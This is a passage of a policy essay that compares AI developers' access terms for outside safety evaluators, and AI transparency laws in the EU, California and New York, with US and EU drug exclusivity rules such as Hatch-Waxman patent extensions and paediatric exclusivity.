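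On paper, Anthropic's terms are better for an evaluator than OpenAI's. A list of categories fixed in advance leaves less to argue about than a general right to protect "non-public information", and METR does not seem to need a list of approved employees. The comparison with banking is less convincing, because a bank examiner works for a regulator and the bank cannot make the examiner leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. The descriptions of Anthropic's terms also come mostly from Anthropic, while evaluators have described the restrictions at OpenAI, so problems at Anthropic may have had less time or occasion to surface.

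For a pilot review in 2025, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. For METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic provided a version of its February 2026 risk report that included five passages cut from the public text. It also provided a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark where its conclusions rest on evidence that readers cannot see, which is a modest but useful way to combine confidential and public disclosure. In November, METR published an assessment of how far Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own model development. NPR reports that the assessment raised concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself.

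The evaluators' independence is less settled than METR's access. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, it works with SecureBio and Accenture, and it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, and Accenture's business includes helping companies and governments adopt AI. A firm that earns money when clients adopt AI has some reason to avoid alarming them, though that does not make its findings unreliable. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, a point that applies to all these evaluators.

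### Laws that compel access

These voluntary arrangements go further than the law in most places. A law can require a developer to publish information, give it to a regulator, or let an evaluator examine the model. Most existing AI laws require publication.

The European Union's AI Act does all three to some extent. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information from a developer. It can also evaluate the model itself if these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a risk that could spread widely through society. It can appoint independent experts to do this and require access through the developer's interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever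 is higher. The officials and experts must protect trade secrets.

This power compels developers to give inside access and offers no reward in return. It is the strongest legal power of its kind considered here, but it is a power to investigate. The Act sets no timetable for using it, so developers might go years without being investigated. In the meantime, they must keep technical documentation ready for the Commission and publish a summary of their training content.

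The Act's Code of Practice comes closer to a standing duty to admit evaluators. A developer that signs its safety chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its riskiest class of models, in addition to its own tests. It can skip the independent tests if the model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. The Code also calls for adequate access, which may include activations, gradients and versions of the model with the fewest safety measures. But the developer chooses the evaluator and initially decides what access is adequate. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that declines must show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

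California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of these risks and discloses how far outside evaluators took part, though the law does not require them to use any. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

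A second California law, AB 2013, took effect on the same day. It requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, with details such as where the data came from and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. xAI has challenged the law in court. These summaries are of limited use to a safety evaluator. They might show that a developer bought scientific papers, but not how many of those papers dealt with pathogens.

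New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it resembles SB 53 in requiring developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but it gives them 72 hours to report, while California normally allows 15 days. Like the two Californian laws, it does not give evaluators a right of access.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an obvious way to measure how well developers meet duties to publish. Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile it by scoring developers on what they disclose about their data, models and use. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The researchers had made the criteria more demanding, so the drop overstates any change in the companies' behaviour, but it hardly suggests progress. The criteria also reward some disclosures that have little to do with danger. For example, one entry in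 Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* concerns a point for naming the company's web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it. Because the index scores public disclosure, a developer gains no points for opening its training records to METR in confidence. It could therefore score poorly even if its evaluators see a great deal, and a developer that admits no evaluators could still score well.

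### What opened and what stayed closed

Without being offered exclusivity, developers have shown evaluators raw reasoning, intermediate checkpoints, parts of the training data, monitoring records and unredacted risk reports. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as also offering source code when an evaluation needs it. Most of this would have seemed a lot to ask two years ago. The developers were responding partly to an embarrassing incident, a rival's promise and pressure from the White House. If a government now offered a valuable reward for the same access, it would be rewarding something that at least two companies already provide without one.

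OpenAI's evaluators cannot read internal messages, speak unsupervised with most of the staff, or see training runs and datasets that the company has not selected for them. None of the published terms allow an evaluator to take away a copy of the weights. Evaluators can see some information that is withheld from the public. OpenAI's evaluators cannot freely publish what they learn about unreleased models, and Anthropic will not publish details of its computing power and training, which it considers commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors.

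It is difficult to tell how much of this secrecy is meant to protect against competitors and how much against bad publicity. Slack messages contain both technical secrets and frank opinions about safety, so a company would have both reasons to withhold them. Protection from competitors would address only the first reason. A developer that fears what evaluators might find can currently narrow an assessment after it has begun and lose little beyond some goodwill.

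## How US drug law extends protection, and what the public learns in return

A drug company can gain or lose billions of dollars in its dealings with the FDA, because American law sets how long it may sell a medicine before cheaper copies arrive. Most of the rules date from the Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act of 1984, usually called the Hatch-Waxman Act.

The Act was largely a compromise between two industries. Generic makers got their short route to approval, without full trials, and a safe harbour, which protects them from patent suits over development work done to win approval. The makers of original drugs got periods of regulatory exclusivity and longer patents. Waxman added a section on releasing safety data to the public, apparently with help from the consumer group Public Citizen.

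### Periods of exclusivity

The periods differ in length, in what a company must do to get them, and in what they block. The twelve-year period comes from a later statute, passed in 2010.

| Length | What earns it | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | Approval of a drug whose active ingredient the FDA has never approved before | Generic makers may not apply. After four years they may, if they challenge a patent |
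| Three years | New clinical studies that the FDA needed in order to approve a change to a known drug, such as a new use | The FDA may not approve generics with that change, but it may approve copies of the older version |
| 180 days | Being the first generic maker to challenge a patent on the drug | The FDA may not approve later challengers |
| Twelve years | Approval of a new biological drug, which is one made from living cells, such as an antibody | The FDA may not approve close copies, called biosimilars |

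Paediatric exclusivity can add six months to the originator's protection.

The five-year period is the standard American example of data exclusivity. A rival may not rely on the originator's FDA file, but it may seek approval by running its own full trials of the same ingredient. A patent is stricter because it binds even a rival that did all the work independently. But rivals rarely repeat such costly trials, so data exclusivity keeps nearly all copies off the market while it lasts.

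Under this protection, the FDA must turn away a generic application that relies on the originator's trials, whether or not the results are public.

The 180-day period rewards a company for challenging another company's exclusivity. Originators list their patents in an FDA register called the Orange Book. A generic maker that wants to enter before the patents expire must declare that each one is invalid or that its copy does not infringe. The originator can then sue, and a prompt suit normally stops the FDA from approving the generic for up to 30 months. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the five-year period and the lawsuit can together delay generics until seven and a half years after the drug's approval. If the challenger wins, every other generic maker benefits, so each would prefer to let a competitor pay for the lawsuit. The Act solves this by letting the first challenger share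 the market with the originator for 180 days before later challengers can enter.

### Making up for lost patent time

An American patent lasts 20 years from filing. For drugs, about 12 or 13 of those years pass before approval. Patent term extension gives some of them back. Christopher Morten (2026), in *The Second Patent Bargain*, sets out the calculation:

extension = half the testing time + all the review time

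Testing time runs from the start of human trials until the company applies for approval, and review time runs from then until the FDA approves the drug. The patent office counts only time after it granted the patent, and it subtracts delays that were the company's fault. The extension cannot exceed five years, and the extended patent cannot last more than fourteen years after approval.

Suppose a company tests a drug for six years after the patent grant and the FDA reviews it for one. The extension would be half of the six years plus the one, or four years, which is within the five-year cap. But if the patent has eleven years left at approval, four more would make fifteen, so the fourteen-year cap cuts the extension to three. The company would get all four years if the patent had nine left, and no extension if it had fourteen.

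A company can extend only one patent for each approval, and the drug's active ingredient must be new. The company must apply within 60 days of approval. The patent office and the FDA then take about three years to decide, and the average extension is a little under three years. By December 2025 the patent office had granted 1,077 extensions, more than nine in ten of them for drugs.

Congress created the extension after drug companies presented evidence that development was taking longer and their effective patent life was shrinking. Makers of pesticides and commercial aircraft also lose patent time to mandatory testing but get no extension.

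The formula depends only on time, so a company gets the same extension whether its trials went well or badly and whether or not anyone outside the FDA can read the results. For the diabetes drug Ozempic, testing lasted 2,970 days and the patent office extended the patent by 1,040 days. The company's application for the extension lists its tests and their dates but gives no results.

### The disclosure Congress promised

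Section 104 of the Act, which Waxman added, is still federal law. Once any of six events has happened, the safety and effectiveness data in a drug's file must be available to anyone who asks, "unless extraordinary circumstances are shown". One of these events is the approval of a generic, or the date when the FDA could first lawfully have approved one. A company can therefore keep its data secret only as long as secrecy might help it against American copies.

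The FDA has never generally released the data. Morten traces this to the 1984 debate, in which executives of Johnson & Johnson and two other companies warned that foreign competitors would use the files. Hatch and senior FDA officials then said on the record that almost every drug would count as an extraordinary circumstance. Waxman answered vaguely, perhaps because a plainer answer would have lost votes. He waited until both houses had passed the bill to declare that it created a "strong presumption" of release, and the FDA followed Hatch's reading instead.

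Morten attributes this to the FDA's workload, not to a conspiracy. The agency had received more than 39,000 requests for documents in 1983 and did not want more work. He argues that "extraordinary" cannot describe an exception covering nearly every drug, and on the wording alone he is surely right. But members of Congress had both readings in front of them when they voted, so they may not all have thought they were promising disclosure. Morten also concedes that section 104 never made releasing data a condition of the patent extension, though Congress put both in the same Act.

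### Extensions that reveal nothing

The Act lets the patent office set disclosure requirements for anyone who applies for an extension and refuse applicants who do not meet them. Under the office's rule, applicants must reveal important facts that count against their claim, and those who hide such facts in bad faith can lose the extension. The office has apparently never refused to extend a drug patent because an applicant broke this rule. Doctors would learn little even from strict enforcement, because the rule concerns a company's entitlement to extra time, not the safety of its drug.

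According to Morten, a patent extension protected Gilead's HIV drug Genvoya and related drugs from 2022 to 2025 and brought the company an estimated $10 billion in extra profits. That figure should be treated with caution, since the 2019 newspaper report Morten cites for it described the extension as "potentially worth billions of dollars". Morten also represented PrEP4All, a patient group that asked the patent office to refuse the extension because Gilead had allegedly withheld important information. The office rejected the petition in 2020. Even if the true figure was a fraction of $10 billion, patients and insurers paid a great deal for three years in which Gilead owed them no new evidence about the drugs.

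Since 2007, the FDA has had to publish summaries of the data and of its own analysis when it approves a drug. Outsiders still mostly lack the companies' detailed reports on each trial. Researchers at Stanford, Johns Hopkins and University College London have sought unpublished data on Leqembi, an Alzheimer's drug that can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain, but the FDA and the manufacturer, Eisai, declined to share it. Eisai has applied for a patent extension. Exondys 51, a treatment for a form of muscular dystrophy, has already received an extension of about three and a half years, although no successful trial has shown that it helps patients.

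### Morten's second bargain

Morten argues that if a patent trades disclosure for a temporary monopoly, extending that monopoly should come with a second disclosure. By then the company knows far more about the drug than it did when it applied for the patent, and the FDA has checked much of that knowledge.

He would have the FDA publish three parts of the company's file on the day the extension takes effect:

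- the clinical overview, in which the company assesses its evidence and explains any safety problems;
- the clinical summary, which sets out the results without commentary;
- the study report for each trial, with the trial's plan and the planned statistical analysis.

The plans let an outsider check whether a company changed its measure of success after seeing the results. Researchers have used such documents to question the benefits of the flu drug Tamiflu and to show that Canada's regulator approved the painkiller OxyContin without properly assessing the risk of addiction. A 2025 review found that study reports often show smaller benefits and greater harms than the articles in medical journals do.

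A company that preferred secrecy could decline the extension. This choice is Morten's main answer to the constitutional objection that forced disclosure takes a company's property without compensation. The patent office might be able to impose the condition under its existing powers, but Morten thinks an act of Congress would be safer. He wants Congress to make publication mandatory and pay for the staff. Otherwise the FDA could neglect this duty as it neglected section 104.

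Companies' oldest objection is that rivals abroad would use the data to get copies approved. Morten replies that regulators in China and India do not rely on these summaries when they approve generics. The FDA could also mark each document and make readers promise not to use it for foreign approvals. European and Canadian regulators have published the same documents on such terms for years, and nobody knows of a company that has tried to misuse them, which is good evidence against the objection. Morten also thinks the reports contain few trade secrets, and he would let companies black out any new laboratory test or trial design.

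Companies might also lose sales if the documents showed that a drug was dangerous or useless. Morten does not try to prevent that loss. He thinks intellectual property should help inventors profit from the value of their inventions, but should not help them hide a lack of value. AI developers similarly fear what an evaluator will find, and Morten's argument gives governments no reason to compensate them for any resulting losses.

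The scheme's weakness is that companies could turn down the extension, and those with the most alarming data would have the strongest reason to do so. A company would probably accept the extra years for a bestselling drug, but it might prefer secrecy for a drug with modest sales and poor results. Many drugs would also fall outside the scheme. A study that Morten cites found that 319 of 698 new drugs approved between 2000 and 2018 had received an extension, though it may have missed a few that were still pending. Doctors would also prescribe a new drug for about three years before they could read the reports, because the patent office takes that long to decide.

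### Exclusivity as a substitute for secrecy

Morten builds on a 2011 argument by the legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg. A company wants to keep its trial data secret mainly to stop competitors from profiting from them, so it has much less need for secrecy if the law already prevents that. Morten quotes her as writing that patents protect innovators from free riders "without the need for secrecy", because the right to exclude survives publication. Data exclusivity also survives publication, because it restricts what the FDA may approve regardless of who has read the data.

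Eisenberg would therefore have companies publish their data as soon as the FDA approves a drug, in return for stronger data exclusivity. This would cover more drugs than Morten's scheme and inform doctors sooner. But the public would have to grant companies additional protection from competition, whereas Morten asks them to disclose more in return for an extension they already get.

The argument holds only as far as exclusivity covers the uses that a company fears. A bar on generics stops a rival from selling a copy, but the rival can still learn which patients responded best, or which measurement failed, and use that knowledge to develop a different drug. This gap seems tolerable for trial results, since publication is partly meant to allow that kind of learning. But it could leave unprotected most of what an AI company wants to protect in its training methods, since a rival could use them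 to build a model that is not a copy.

### How well the Act has worked

The Act has succeeded in bringing generics to market. They now fill about nine in ten American prescriptions, compared with roughly one in five in 1984. The FDA reported in 2019 that a generic typically cost 39% less than the original when one company made it, and more than 95% less when six or more did. Patients and insurers lose savings on this scale for each year a generic is delayed.

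The patent side of the Act looks much worse. In *Beyond the Pharmaceutical Patent Arms Race* (2026), Maya Durvasula and Lisa Larrimore Ouellette examine the chemically simple drugs that the FDA approved between 1985 and 2014. The number of patents per drug rose sharply, but the average time before generics arrived stayed about the same. The asthma drug Singulair, approved in 1998, had one patent, and the FDA approved a generic the day that patent expired, about fourteen years after Singulair's own approval. Esbriet, a lung drug approved in 2014, eventually had 20 patents that should have kept generics off the market for nearly nineteen years, but the first generic arrived after eight because generic makers challenged the patents.

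So companies acquire more patents, generic makers challenge more of them, and neither side gains much time. Durvasula and Ouellette estimate that these lawsuits cost roughly $2 billion to $4 billion a year. They also say that nobody can predict when a given drug will face competition, which discourages companies from improving the drug and makes planning harder for patients and doctors.

The industry argues that developing drugs is slow and risky, and that later patents protect real improvements which companies could not otherwise afford to make. If the second claim were right and extra patents reflected valuable research, drugs with many patents should tend to do better on measures such as the number of patients they serve. Durvasula and Ouellette tested this and found no such relationship on any measure they tried. Their result counts against large patent collections in general, though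 a particular later patent may still have protected something useful.

The first part of the defence is stronger. Durvasula and Ouellette do not claim to have measured whether society gains or loses overall, because nobody knows precisely how much research would disappear if protection were shorter. They would also replace patent protection with a period of exclusivity granted by the FDA, because a company must patent a drug before anyone knows whether it works. The FDA has that evidence by the time it approves a drug, and Congress could set the terms so that the drugs that help patients most are also the most profitable to develop. Similar bills came before Congress repeatedly from 2011 to 2016, at one point with 48 Republican and 47 Democratic cosponsors. Because the FDA would both hold the data and grant the exclusivity, it would also be well placed to make publication a condition, though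 the case for the change does not depend on that.

The extension formula may also discourage companies from researching diseases such as Alzheimer's, where trials take many years. Erika Lietzan and Kristina Acri, whose work Morten cites, found that drugs with longer trials end up with less protected time on the market, even after extensions. The formula gives back only half the testing time and then applies the caps. Lietzan and Acri see this as a flaw that works against patients, but their criticism is also a complaint that the industry's protection is sometimes too short.

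### Conditional protection in Europe

The European Union has just changed its rules so that companies must earn more of their exclusivity. The European Parliament gave final approval on 25 November 2026. EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) reports that the law enters into force on 23 December and that most of it applies from December 2028.

European law gives a new medicine a period of data protection, its version of data exclusivity, and then a period of market protection, when a generic maker may apply for approval but not yet sell. Until now, a new medicine has received eight years of data protection and two of market protection, with one more year available. The law firm Cooley (2025) describes the change as a move from 8+2+1 to 8+1(+1+1). The eight years remain, although the European Commission had wanted to shorten them. Only one year of market protection is automatic,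 and a company must qualify for any extension.

The maximum protection is still eleven years (The Brussels Times, *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs*, 2026), but companies will now get nine of those years automatically instead of ten. The EU has thus created an incentive without lengthening the maximum monopoly, by making companies earn a year they used to get automatically.

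Summaries of the political deal differ on how a company earns the additional time. European Pharmaceutical Review's *Europe edges closer to formalising new ‘Pharma package’ industry rules* describes one extra year for innovative medicines that meet two of three conditions. World Pharma Today lists three grounds that each add a year, within the eleven-year limit: meeting an unmet medical need, offering a significant clinical benefit over existing treatments, and, for a new active substance, running trials in several member states. The first two grounds reward medical value and the third rewards a way of producing evidence, but none requires a company to publish anything.

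The industry would have preferred longer protection. Fierce Pharma's *European legislators reach agreement on sweeping overhaul to pharma policies* quotes the European drug makers' federation as calling the final legislation "not strong enough to move the needle". The federation considered the data protection terms better than those in earlier proposals, but not good enough to attract global investment in research. Most of the law will not apply for another two years, so nobody can yet test that prediction or find out how many companies will change their research to earn the extra protection.

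## Six extra months for studies in children

Doctors often give children medicines that companies have tested only in adults. This is risky, because children may absorb a drug differently or have different side effects. According to the FDA's *Historic milestone* (2022), before 1997 more than 80% of drugs approved in the United States had no child-specific information in their labelling, the official prescribing guidance. Doctors were prescribing the drugs to children anyway, so companies had little to gain from testing them in children. In 1994 the FDA encouraged companies to collect more data, but few new studies followed, so in 1997 Congress created the six-month reward, called paediatric exclusivity.

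The six-month extension for studies in children is the closest American drug law comes to the government trading exclusivity for information. The FDA decides what it wants to know, and the company can refuse. A scheme that rewarded AI developers for letting evaluators run particular tests would work in much the same way.

### From request to reward

Under the U.S. Code's *Pediatric studies of drugs*, the FDA sends the company a written request that specifies the studies and sets a deadline. The company has 180 days to say when it will start, or to decline and give its reasons. If it agrees, it runs the studies with a form of the drug suited to each age group and submits its reports. The FDA then has 180 days to accept or reject them. It may consider only whether the studies fairly respond to the request, follow accepted scientific principles and meet its reporting rules.

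If the FDA accepts the reports, it adds six months to any protection the drug still has, so a drug with none left gets no extension. Five years of exclusivity for a new active ingredient become five and a half, and the FDA cannot approve generics until six months after a listed patent expires. The extension covers sales to adults as well as children, so it can be very valuable even if few children take the drug.

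Companies can also propose studies. *Drug Development for Pediatric Populations* reports that by the end of August 2010 the FDA had received 610 proposals, issued 394 written requests (320 of them in response to a proposal) and granted exclusivity for 173 drugs. James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, which campaigns for cheaper medicines, says that companies lobby for these requests (Love 2026, *Proposals for Reforms*, which also sets out the reforms discussed below). Even so, the FDA writes the final terms and decides whether the company has met them. A drug company can refuse a request or ask the FDA to amend it, but it cannot narrow the studies on its own and still collect the reward. OpenAI's embedded assessors lack the FDA's power over terms, since OpenAI selects the models and data they see.

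### Paying for the study, whatever it finds

The company gets the same six months whether the drug works in children, fails or turns out to be dangerous. If the reward depended on a good result, companies would have a reason to choose easy tests, present doubtful results favourably and avoid studying the drugs most likely to fail, which may be the ones doctors most need to be warned about.

One of the drugs examined in *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program* (Li, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2007) treated depression and anxiety. Its trials did not show that it worked in children, and its label gained a prominent warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The company still stood to gain an estimated $242 million from the extension. The evidence behind the FDA's warnings about antidepressants in young people came mostly from studies that companies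 did to earn exclusivity.

Companies still care what the studies find, even though the reward is the same either way. A newly discovered side effect in children can damage sales to adults, as Li and colleagues point out, so a company that suspects a problem may prefer to decline the request.

The FDA may also grant the extra six months for a study from which doctors learn little. In the same sample, a trial of a diabetes drug produced too little data to recommend using the drug in children, yet the company gained an estimated $134 million. Since the FDA must accept studies that fairly respond to its request, it needs to ask for studies likely to settle the question.

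### What doctors and the public learned

By 2007 the programme had produced more than 300 studies, and more than 115 products had new paediatric information in their labelling. Li and colleagues report that about a third of these labelling changes revealed an important difference between children and adults in dosing, safety or effectiveness. They also looked at all 59 products for which companies submitted studies from 2002 to 2004. Twelve proved ineffective in children, nine had new safety information and five needed a different dose, with some products in more than one group.

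By September 2022, the FDA had counted more than 1,000 drugs and biological products with new paediatric labelling. That total covers every law that encourages or requires studies in children, so it does not show the effect of the reward alone. But companies had done little when the FDA only encouraged studies, and they did hundreds once it could offer extra exclusivity. This is fairly good evidence that the reward worked in its early years.

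The programme was less successful at getting results into medical journals. A 2006 study in JAMA by Daniel Benjamin of Duke University and colleagues covered every trial that companies had conducted for exclusivity between 1998 and 2004. Of the 253 studies, 113 (45%) had appeared in peer-reviewed journals (FDAnews, *Not All Pediatric Trial Results Published Despite Federal Program*). Companies published 54% of the studies that led to a favourable labelling change and 36% of those that led to an unfavourable one (Duke Health, *Study Finds Safety Test Results on Children's Drugs Not Always Reaching Physicians*).

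A later review by Benjamin's group covered 365 trials. HealthDay reports that 33 products had gained safety information for children, but journals had published the studies for only 16 of them. Seven of those articles did not highlight the FDA's conclusions.

Drug companies may be no worse than universities at publishing trials in children. In *Evaluation of Publication of Pediatric Drug Trials*, Srivastava and Bourgeois (2021) followed 189 randomised trials in children, only some of them run by companies. About 42% remained unpublished after a median of 3.6 years, and the rate was almost the same for industry-funded and academically funded trials. But the public had given the companies in Benjamin's study six extra months of monopoly for each drug, so it might reasonably have expected to see the results.

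Congress dealt with part of this problem in 2007. The FDA must now publish its own medical, statistical and pharmacological reviews within 210 days of receiving a company's report. It must also order the company to put the results in the drug's labelling, even if they are negative or inconclusive. Anyone can compare the reviews with the FDA's requests, which it posts in its *List of Determinations Including Written Request*. The law still protects trade secrets, so the company gives its full report to the FDA in confidence and the public reads the FDA's analysis.

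### What the studies cost and what companies earned

Li and colleagues chose nine of the 59 products, one from each area of medicine. They estimated the cost of the trials from the companies' final reports and a database of research contracts, then compared it with the after-tax profit from six more months of sales. The studies for a typical drug cost $12.3 million, and the median net gain was $134 million. Results ranged from a loss of $8.9 million to a gain of $508 million. Five of the nine had annual sales above $1 billion, compared with 22% of all 59, so the typical company in the programme probably gained much less than $134 million.

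Sinha and colleagues (2018), in JAMA Internal Medicine, examined a larger and later group of 54 drugs that received the extension between 2007 and 2012, after 141 trials with 20,240 children. *Do the Rewards of Pediatric Exclusivity Outweigh the Benefits?* (Brennan, 2018) reports that 31 of the drugs proved safe and effective in children in at least one trial. The median cost was $36.4 million per drug. For the 48 drugs with financial data, the median net return was $176 million, and the median ratio of net return to cost was 680%. The middle half of the ratios ran from 80% to 1,270% (Healio, 2018), so a quarter of these drugs earned a net return of no more than 80% of their cost.

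A smaller study suggests that the pattern has continued. Sarpatwari, Bendicksen and colleagues (2024), in *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs*, found that the trials for four cancer drugs cost an average of $39 million per drug, while the extension brought in an average of $309 million in revenue. The revenue figures, some of which are projections, ranged from $42 million for eribulin to $741 million for ruxolitinib. Three of the four drugs gained no approved use in children.

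Another weakness is that the reward allows long delays. The FDA granted the four extensions in that study 11 to 13 years after it first approved the drugs. The extra months come at the end of a drug's protection, so a company gains little from finishing the research early, and children may take the drug for a decade before anyone knows whether it suits them. AI models become outdated much faster than drugs, so a reward that allowed such delays would be of little use to an AI evaluator.

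### Two drugs compared

Two of the nine drugs Li and colleagues studied, one for acid reflux and one for bacterial infections, show why returns vary so much. Trials of both drugs led the FDA to approve them for use in children.

| Millions of dollars | Reflux drug | Antibacterial drug |
|---|---|---|
| Annual sales, after discounts | 3,811 | 28.3 |
| Six months of sales | 1,906 | 14.2 |
| Profit on those sales after tax | 667 | 5.0 |
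| Value of that profit when the company submitted the studies | 514.8 | 4.3 |
| Cost of the trials, before tax | 9.9 | 18.9 |
| Cost of the trials, after tax | 6.9 | 13.2 |
| **Net gain or loss** | **+507.9** | **−8.9** |

(Profit is half of sales, less 30% tax. The fourth row is lower than the third because the extra sales were still some years away.)

The antibacterial trials cost almost twice as much as the reflux drug trials and enrolled 614 children, compared with 216. Yet the maker of the reflux drug gained half a billion dollars, while the maker of the antibacterial lost money. The reward depends on how much of the drug the company sells, often mostly to adults, and not on how difficult the studies are or how valuable their results are.

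These figures overstate the gain somewhat, because Li and colleagues count all sales in the extra six months as a benefit of the extension, even though a company keeps some customers after generics arrive. Sarpatwari and colleagues assume that generics take 55% of the market in the first six months. On that assumption, the reflux drug would still have gained about $276 million.

By the same arithmetic, a company whose studies cost the median $12.3 million would need annual sales of roughly $50 million to break even, before allowing for the delay. Some drugs with modest sales do enter the programme, and 23 of the 59 products sold less than $150 million a year. But the sample includes only drugs that companies chose to study, so it cannot show how many they left unstudied because the reward was too small.

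Delayed generics also cost public insurers money. A study of three classes of drugs estimated that six-month extensions cost Utah's Medicaid programme, which covers people on low incomes, $2.2 million over 18 months. The study projected a national cost of $430 million, according to *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines?*. Love, Ress and Cassedy (2023), in *Mismatch between the cost to perform pediatric extension trials*, give the example of Gilead's HIV drug Genvoya. The FDA asked Gilead to study about 40 children, and the drug had American sales of $2.3 billion in 2021.

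An AI scheme that extended some commercial privilege by a fixed period would have the same fault. Developers with the largest revenues would gain the most, and a small developer with a dangerous model might gain too little to take part, even though evaluating either kind of developer's model could cost about the same.

### When studies are compulsory

Congress added a separate obligation in 2003 with the Pediatric Research Equity Act. The FDA may now require studies in children when a company seeks approval for a new active ingredient, use, dose, form or route of administration. According to the guidance quoted in FDA Law Blog's *The Dark Side of PREA* (2026), drugs for officially designated rare diseases are generally exempt, and some cancer drugs have needed paediatric investigations since 2020.

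The obligation has the advantage of applying to drugs with small sales, but companies often meet it late. McGonigle, Naci and colleagues (2025), in *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, tracked the studies that the agency required for new drugs approved from 2011 to 2023. Of 222 studies due by the end of 2024, companies had completed 54 (24%) on time and 122 (55%) in all. Approvals for use in children took an average of 5.7 years to reach the label. Findings that a drug was unsafe or ineffective in children took an average of 8.3 years, though only seven drugs had such findings.

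McGonigle and colleagues attribute some delays to the difficulty of recruiting enough children and some parents' reluctance to enrol them, rather than to companies. The FDA also had few ways to put pressure on companies. It could send a letter once a final deadline had passed, but the law specifically barred it from fining companies over these studies.

A company can sometimes earn the six extra months for work it already has to do, because the FDA may include compulsory studies in a written request. Between September 2007 and June 2010, companies completed 122 studies under the reward programme, and 71 of them also counted towards the compulsory requirement. Many compulsory studies run late, and the reward may have got these finished sooner, but nobody has shown that it did. The public may have paid a great deal for studies that companies had to do anyway. Similarly, a reward for AI developers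 could go to some that already give evaluators access.

The European Union deliberately combines the obligation and the reward. Under its 2006 regulation, a company seeking approval for a new medicine must normally agree a plan for studies in children with the regulator. If it completes the plan, it can get six more months on its supplementary protection certificate, the European form of patent term extension. Drugs for rare diseases get two more years of market exclusivity instead. *Regulation (EC) No 1901/2006 on medicinal products for paediatric use* grants the reward for conducting the studies, whether or not they show that the product works in children.

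Since European companies must do the studies in any case, the extension mainly compensates them. The requirement means that drugs with small sales get studied too, but the extension still earns the maker of a best-seller far more than the studies cost. To qualify, the company must also have the medicine authorised in every member state and include the relevant results in its product information, so the reward depends on public disclosure, though only of a summary.

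### Whether to keep the six months

Congress renewed the American programme in 2002 and 2007 and removed its expiry date in 2012. The best argument for keeping it is what doctors and parents have learned from it. Li and colleagues calculate that, for about a third of the 59 products, doctors had been using the wrong dose or exposing children to risks with little prospect of benefit. The programme also reaches drugs already on the market, for which the FDA has only limited power to demand studies. The government needs no budget for it and pays nothing for a study a company abandons.

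In 2007 some critics wanted to cut the reward to three months. Li and colleagues warned that companies might then stop studying less profitable drugs, such as those for infections and high blood pressure. Their figures only partly support this warning. Eight of the nine drugs would still have made money with three months, and the ninth, an antibacterial, lost money even with six. But the estimated gain on the blood-pressure drug would have fallen from $41 million to $15 million, and a company that expected higher costs might not have risked the study.

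In August 2026 Love proposed shortening the extension according to annual sales. A drug that sells less than $250 million a year would still get six months. One that sells between $250 million and $1 billion would get three months, and one that sells more would get one month. The reflux drug would have gained about $79 million instead of $508 million, still more than eleven times the after-tax cost of its trials. The proposal would save the public a lot of money on such drugs, but it would not help the maker of the antibacterial.

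The sharp thresholds would also produce odd results. A drug with annual sales of $240 million would earn six months, or $120 million in protected sales, while one with annual sales of $1.1 billion would earn one month, or about $92 million. A sliding scale would avoid this.

Love would also have the government pay someone else to run a trial whenever the extension would cost the public far more than the trial. Love thinks the FDA could do this without new legislation. Sinha and colleagues likewise suggest that direct federal funding might cost consumers less in the long run and benefit public health as much. Publicly funded trials could cover drugs with small sales or no remaining protection, and the law already lets the FDA refer unprotected drugs to a federal research programme. But Congress would have to fund the trials, whereas the cost of an extension is spread across everyone who pays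 for the drug.

Sinha and colleagues also propose a fixed award for each requested study, which the company could claim when it finished the study. This would keep the best feature of the present system, payment for completed work whatever the result, but the amount would no longer depend on the drug's sales. Companies would also get their money sooner, instead of waiting years for their patents to expire.

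To set a fixed award, the FDA would need to know roughly what studies cost, and companies rarely publish that. Love would require every company that receives the extension to report its spending on the trials and its sales during the extra six months. The FDA would also have to publish estimates of the studies' cost and the cost to the public before requesting them.

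## Rewards for rare-disease drugs, antibiotics and neglected diseases

American law also rewards drug companies for working on diseases that would otherwise earn them too little. Rare-disease drugs get seven years of exclusivity, and some antibiotics get five extra years. Companies that develop drugs for certain neglected diseases get a voucher, which they can sell, for a faster FDA review of another drug. None of these rewards is for disclosure, but experience with them suggests three tests for any reward, including a reward for AI developers. A company should not be able to collect the reward by relabelling what it already does. The reward should arrive while the product is still earning money. If the reward is a faster review, the reviewers should be able to handle the extra work.

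### Orphan drugs

An orphan drug is one for a rare disease, which the Orphan Drug Act of 1983 now defines as a disease affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans. A company can also qualify by showing that it could not expect to recover its costs. At first this was the only way to qualify, and few companies tried it. Congress added the 200,000 threshold in 1984. For seven years after approving an orphan drug, the FDA may not approve the same drug from another company for the same use. The Act also created a tax credit, originally worth half the cost of clinical trials.

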